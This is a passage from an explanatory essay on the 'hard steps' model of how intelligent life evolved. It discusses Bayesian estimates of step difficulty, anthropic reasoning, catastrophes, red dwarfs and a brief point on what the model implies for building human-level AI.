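The best estimate is now between two and three steps, but this is a smaller change than it looks, because four or five steps are still plausible. If 1.7 Gyr remain, four hard steps would leave at least that much time in 24 percent of cases, and five would in 17 percent. The new estimate also depends on how rock weathers. Over the full range of values that Graham and colleagues tested, plants have between 0.5 and 1.86 Gyr left, which corresponds to eight steps at the low end and two at the high end.

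Using plants to set the deadline has a further problem. The 65°C limit comes from a grass that grows in hot volcanic soil and can survive such temperatures for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a virus-infected fungus. Intelligence could probably no longer evolve on a planet where only plants like this survive on land. If the window for large-brained animals closes several hundred million years before the last plants die, the estimate goes back up towards Watson's four.

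Fewer hard steps does not necessarily mean that intelligence is more common. Graham and colleagues suggest that it may be, but ScienceAlert's *Scientists Calculated the Ultimate Lifespan of Earth's Biosphere* also quotes their caveat that hard steps can be arbitrarily improbable. Ignoring the order of the steps, four steps that each succeed on one planet in a thousand are together as improbable as two that each succeed on one in a million.

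### The genetic code and language as the only two thresholds

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) reach a count of two without using dates. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, they argue that the decisive obstacles were the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. Carter proposed much the same two candidates in 1983.

Prokopenko and colleagues think both changes required a code and something to interpret it, each of little use without the other. Genes encode proteins, but the machinery that reads the code is itself made from instructions in the genes. Language similarly needs speakers who already share the rules for interpreting it. Prokopenko and colleagues count a transition as a bottleneck only if symbols come to stand for functions, an interpreter carries out those functions, and the coded information helps to build or maintain that interpreter.

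Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to explain why such a change might be improbable. Early molecules, or early speakers, gain from a shared code only if enough of them use it. The paper argues that the route to a shared code may resemble a narrow mountain ridge, where small errors or cheating are enough to send a population down one side. They present this as a conjecture and do not estimate how often populations would reach a shared code.

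The three conditions give a principled reason for choosing these two steps, which most lists lack. They don't show that the other candidates were easy, and Prokopenko and colleagues accept that transitions outside their definition may also have been difficult. The dates also fit slightly poorly with only two hard steps. On the dates used by McCabe and Lucas, about 3.5 Gyr passed between the genetic code and language. With two hard steps, the chance of a gap at least that long is 9 percent if Earth has 1 Gyr left and 15 percent if it has 1.7 Gyr. These probabilities are not low enough to reject the proposal, but a third hard step between the two, such as the origin of complex cells, would make the long gap easier to explain.

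### What the limit on n means for artificial intelligence

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, applied the upper limit on n to the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because blind evolution managed it. But evolution may have succeeded only through extraordinary luck, which a selection effect would hide from us. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a selection effect could hide a few hard steps but not hundreds, since hundreds would have left almost no time before Earth became uninhabitable. AI developers would therefore have at most a few of evolution's lucky innovations to reproduce, though even one could be almost impossibly difficult. In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman narrows down where such a step could be. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved fairly high intelligence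 separately, so reaching their level probably took no hard step much after the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. A hard step could still lie in the early nervous system that they all inherited, or between animal and human intelligence.

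## Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimate of how improbable the steps were

Hanson and Watson assumed that the steps were hard and asked about their spacing and number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the list of steps (in the fullest version, the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and asked what the dates imply about each step's expected waiting time, which they allowed to be anything from a few minutes to 10 billion Gyr. The dates are strong evidence that the steps were not all easy, but they do not show whether a step was hard or astronomically hard.

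### How the calculation works

The calculation is Bayesian. It gives every possible set of waiting times a starting weight, the prior, and multiplies each weight by the likelihood, which is the probability of Earth's dates if those waiting times were correct. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the posterior.

As in Hanson's derivation, each step has a constant chance per unit of time once the step before it is complete. If the steps took t₁, …, tₙ and their expected waiting times are τ₁, …, τₙ, the likelihood is

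[(1/τ₁) e^(−t₁/τ₁) × … × (1/τₙ) e^(−tₙ/τₙ)] / P(all n steps finish within T).

The division corrects for the observation selection effect, since nobody could observe a history in which the steps did not finish within the habitable window T. When all the waits are very long, the numerator is close to 1/(τ₁…τₙ) and the denominator is close to Tⁿ/(n! × τ₁…τₙ). The waiting times cancel, so the likelihood approaches n!/Tⁿ rather than zero as the waits grow longer.

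The simplest case is a single step that took 2 Gyr in a window of 5.2 Gyr:

| Expected waiting time (Gyr) | Likelihood (per Gyr) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000002 |
| 1 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.202 |
| 1,000 | 0.192 |
| 10 billion | 0.192 |

The date nearly rules out a wait of 0.1 Gyr, but it favors the best-fitting wait, about 3.6 Gyr, over a wait of 10 billion Gyr by only 8 percent.

### The choice of prior

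The dates provide little information about long waits, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues spread the prior evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a wait between 1 and 10 Gyr is as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000 Gyr. This suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how long a step should take. A prior spread evenly over the waiting times themselves would put 99 percent of its weight on waits above 10⁸ Gyr.

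The lower limit of the range, 10⁻¹⁴ Gyr, is about five minutes, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. The upper limit, 10¹⁰ Gyr, is harder to justify, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that any choice would be controversial. They defend very long waits by analogy with proteins. A chain of 300 amino acids could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, so a random search for the right one would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably, but there was no such selection before life began. The analogy is a good reason to take extreme waits seriously, but not to think them as likely as moderate ones, as the prior assumes.

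### The results, and an error in the thresholds

With four steps, the published prior assigns a probability of 0.18 to waiting times short enough for more than 1 percent of Earth-like planets to complete all four. After the update, this probability is 0.0003. The probability that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing them exceeds 10^(−24) falls from 0.71 to 0.11. The observable universe contains very roughly 10²⁴ stars, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that we may well be alone in it.

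However, these figures do not fit the prior that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe. With two steps and a longest wait of 10¹⁰ Gyr for each, the lowest possible chance of completing both is 5.2²/(2 × 10²⁰), or about 10^(−19). Yet their table for two steps puts 32 percent of the posterior weight below 10^(−24). The published numbers match the model closely if the thresholds are powers of e (about 2.718) instead of 10, so they probably mixed up natural and base-10 logarithms. The "10^(−24)" column would then refer to e^(−24), a chance of about 4 in 100 billion.

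Applying the stated prior to the stated thresholds gives approximately the following for four steps:

| Chance of finishing | Published weight, before and after | Recalculated weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 percent | 0.18, 0.0003 | 0.22, 0.001 |
| Above 10^(−12) | 0.39, 0.014 | 0.79, 0.18 |
| Above 10^(−24) | 0.71, 0.11 | 0.99, 0.85 |

The main conclusion still holds, since hardly any weight remains on a chance above 1 percent. But the case for our being alone in the observable universe becomes much weaker, because only about 15 percent of the weight is on a chance below 10^(−24).

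### What the data do and what the prior does

Even the fall from 0.22 to 0.001 overstates the effect of the dates. The prior starts high because its range includes the possibility that complex cells or language typically arise within minutes. It puts about 14 percent of its weight on all four waits being shorter than the window. If the range began at a million years instead, that share would be 0.7 percent even without any fossil evidence.

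The upper limit has even more influence at the other end. Raising it from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ Gyr would cut the recalculated weight above 10^(−24) from 0.85 to about 0.13, without any new evidence. If intelligent life is rare, the estimate of how rare it is therefore depends almost entirely on the prior.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculated how low the upper limit would have to be to reverse their result. For three steps, they found that one would have to rule out waits above 40 Gyr in advance to give even 10 percent of the weight to a better than 10 percent chance of finishing. The table for this calculation seems to contain the same error, and the limit should be nearer 500 Gyr. They consider such limits unreasonably strict given how little anyone knows about these transitions. That seems fair for the origin of life, which no one can fully explain. It is less clear for intelligence,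 because a biologist who thinks that language evolved gradually under selection has some reason to doubt a wait of a trillion years.

### Evidence that would change the result

Finding that a step had happened twice would change the estimate most. If a step had x Gyr in which to happen again, the chance that it did so at least once is 1 − e^(−x/τ), where τ is the expected wait. For x = 2 Gyr, this is 0.2 percent if the expected wait is 1,000 Gyr and 2 in 10 billion if it is 10¹⁰ Gyr, so a second occurrence would practically rule out the longest waits. Multicellular life is thought to have arisen more than 40 times, so it can't have been astronomically hard. Spiegel and Turner had made the same point about the origin of life in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), which found that life's early start is consistent with an arbitrarily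 low chance of life arising.

Earlier dates for the steps would weaken the result much less. Evidence of complex cells from 3 Gyr ago would not rule out an expected wait of more than 1,000 Gyr. The date of life's origin would show that it was not extremely rare only if it fell within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable. A far longer habitable future would also overturn the result, because the steps would then have finished early in the habitable window, which is unlikely if they were hard.

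Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a lack of oxygen could explain the delay, as Mills and colleagues later proposed. In this version, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose 0.8 Gyr ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 0.34 Gyr ago. Both steps then look fairly quick, so fast rates gain weight. They report that over 60 percent of the weight still falls on a chance below 10^(−12), though if this threshold has the same fault, the correct figure is about 6 in a million. The test does not explain why oxygen rose when it did or why complex cells took so long to evolve.

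Research into the steps themselves could also prove the model wrong by finding an easy route to each one. The model predicts that some puzzles, such as how early life copied its genes accurately before it had error-correcting machinery, will be explained only by very rare events.

### Whether our existence favors a crowded universe

So far, the calculation has not counted our existence as evidence about how common intelligent life is. The self-indication assumption does count it, by favoring hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, other things being equal. If one possible universe has 10 civilizations like ours and another has 10 billion, this assumption makes us a billion times more likely to be in the second.

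Multiplying the likelihood by the number of observers would undo the result, because that number is proportional to the chance that all the steps finish in time, which is what the likelihood was divided by. The remaining likelihood falls towards zero as the waits grow. With the dates used above, four waits of 1,000 Gyr would fit about 30 billion times worse than waits equal to the times the steps actually took.

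Olum (2000) defends the assumption with a thought experiment in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Without the assumption, you should be 99 percent sure of heads, since only one in a hundred of the people created after tails would be in those rooms. With the assumption, you should favor tails by 100 to one before seeing your room number. Seeing the number then favors heads by the same factor, so the odds end up even.

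Olum thinks even odds are correct because being created is like being picked at random from a large pool of volunteers, which is more likely when the experimenter needs a thousand people. The other answer assumes you were bound to be included, which can't be true of everyone in a thousand rooms. It also makes your confidence in tails jump strangely. If heads creates no one, you can be certain of tails, but if heads creates one person and tails creates ten billion, this answer makes the two equally likely until you see your room number.

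Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set the assumption aside because it would also practically guarantee that the universe is enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers observed, and would favor any bizarre theory that posits enough observers, such as one in which every planet has countless copies on other planes. Brewer and colleagues show that under a closely related rule, someone who started from a prior spread over orders of magnitude and knew only that they existed would become 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Under the rule they prefer, our existence counts only against theories on which there would probably be no observers anywhere.

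These objections are serious, but they don't rebut Olum's argument about the coin. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* rejects the arguments for the self-indication assumption, and even Whitmire, who thinks our existence is evidence that life starts easily, calls the assumption controversial. The 2021 result therefore holds only for those who reject the assumption, and philosophers have not settled whether to reject it.

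### Later work on life's early start

Since 2021, the evidence has changed most for the origin of life. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) used the genetic date of about 4.2 Gyr ago for the last common ancestor, only 0.2 Gyr after the oceans formed. He applied a formula from his 2020 paper, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, which compares a fast origin with a slow one when intelligence may also have been slow to evolve. If life had appeared by a time t after the oceans formed, the odds in favor of a fast origin are at least T/(2t), provided the window is long enough. With T = 5.3 Gyr and t = 0.204 Gyr, this gives 13 to one. The oldest fossils he considered, from 3.7 Gyr ago, give less than four to one.

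The odds of 13 to one exceed the usual ten-to-one threshold for strong evidence, and Kipping found that they stay above ten to one however long Earth remains habitable. But the 2 in the formula comes from assuming just two steps, life and intelligence. If life was the first of four hard steps, the chance that it took 0.204 Gyr or less is 14.5 percent, so the odds fall to about seven to one. Kipping also warns that the new date may not stand up to scrutiny.

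An easy origin of life would remove one step but leave the others unchanged, so simple life could be common and intelligent life still extremely rare. In the three-step version of the 2021 model, moving the origin of life from 0.4 to 0.1 Gyr after the oceans formed raised the published weight on a chance above 1 percent only from 0.0022 to 0.0064.

### Catastrophes that undo steps

A step that happened quickly may still have been hard, as Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show by extending the model to include catastrophes. If a catastrophe typically wipes out the first primitive cells every 50 million years, the next step has to follow within about that time or life has to start again. On planets where life completes all the steps, the vulnerable steps therefore happen close together, however hard they are.

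In one version with six hard steps, catastrophes can destroy the results of the first two. When catastrophes are frequent enough, the first three steps happen almost at once and the other three are spread evenly over the remaining time, so an observer would see what looked like four hard steps. Watson had merged three early transitions into one because they happened so close together, but in this model all three could have been hard. If complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, the later steps speed up instead, so the past 500 million years could also contain several hard steps.

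Under the extension, counts of hard steps that assume even spacing may be too low. The model also becomes harder to test, because with suitable catastrophes it can fit both clustered and evenly spaced steps.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall used the same model to examine a rival explanation, neocatastrophism, in which the steps were easy but catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts delayed intelligence until these events became rarer across the galaxy. They found that, if this were true, steps safe from the catastrophes should have happened early. Gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, yet complex cells, which arose in the oceans, took more than a billion years to appear. Intelligence would also have arisen at such different times that some civilizations should be hundreds of millions of years ahead of us, but we see no sign of them.

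### Why we do not orbit a red dwarf

The model also implies that nearly all observers would eventually live around red dwarfs if planets there were as suitable as Earth. Red dwarfs are smaller and dimmer than the Sun, make up about three quarters of stars, and typically last about a trillion years. The chance of completing n hard steps in a window of length T grows as Tⁿ, so a window of 1,000 Gyr instead of 5 Gyr makes success 40,000 times more likely for two steps and 1.6 billion times more likely for four.

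This scaling fails if the steps are only moderately hard, because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021) gives the example of a planet with a 5 percent chance of becoming inhabited. A star that lasted 100 times longer could not raise that chance to 500 percent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes red dwarfs less suitable for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000. These stars produce violent flares, and their planets may keep one side permanently facing the star. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, object that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. For example, many planets seem to be covered in ocean, which would protect life from most of these problems.

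They start from a different puzzle, why humans seem to have arrived so early. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 percent of civilizations should appear as early as ours under most of their assumptions. They explain this by proposing that some civilizations spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent others from arising in the regions they take over. This sets a deadline long before red dwarfs burn out, which prevents later observers from appearing. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

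A deadline explains why we are early better than it explains why we orbit a star like the Sun rather than a red dwarf. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) compared several explanations for both facts together. The facts were about 1,600 times more likely under the hypothesis that small stars produce no observers than under luck, and about 70 times more likely than under a universal deadline. But his model leaves out hard steps and treats all suitable stars as equally likely to have observers after a delay of 3 Gyr. Including hard steps would probably weaken the deadline explanation further, because many red dwarfs are much older than the Sun, so life around them has had more time to complete the steps. Hanson and colleagues themselves find that if planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 Gyr and there were more than about four hard steps, fewer than 10 percent of the stars that have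 produced advanced life by now should be as young as the Sun.

The self-indication assumption gives the deadline some indirect support. Kipping (2026) points out in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that the assumption favors a universe full of civilizations, so anyone who accepts it has to explain why we see none. One possible explanation is that expanding civilizations stop new observers from arising. In his simple model, the assumption favors a universe that is about 63 percent full.

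The two explanations are compatible, but telescopes can test the one that relies on red dwarfs being poorly suited to life. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 have no atmosphere, while the results for a third, further from the star, are inconclusive. This fits the 2021 prediction, but one star is weak evidence. If many red dwarfs have temperate planets with lasting atmospheres and oceans, the prediction would become doubtful and an early deadline more plausible.
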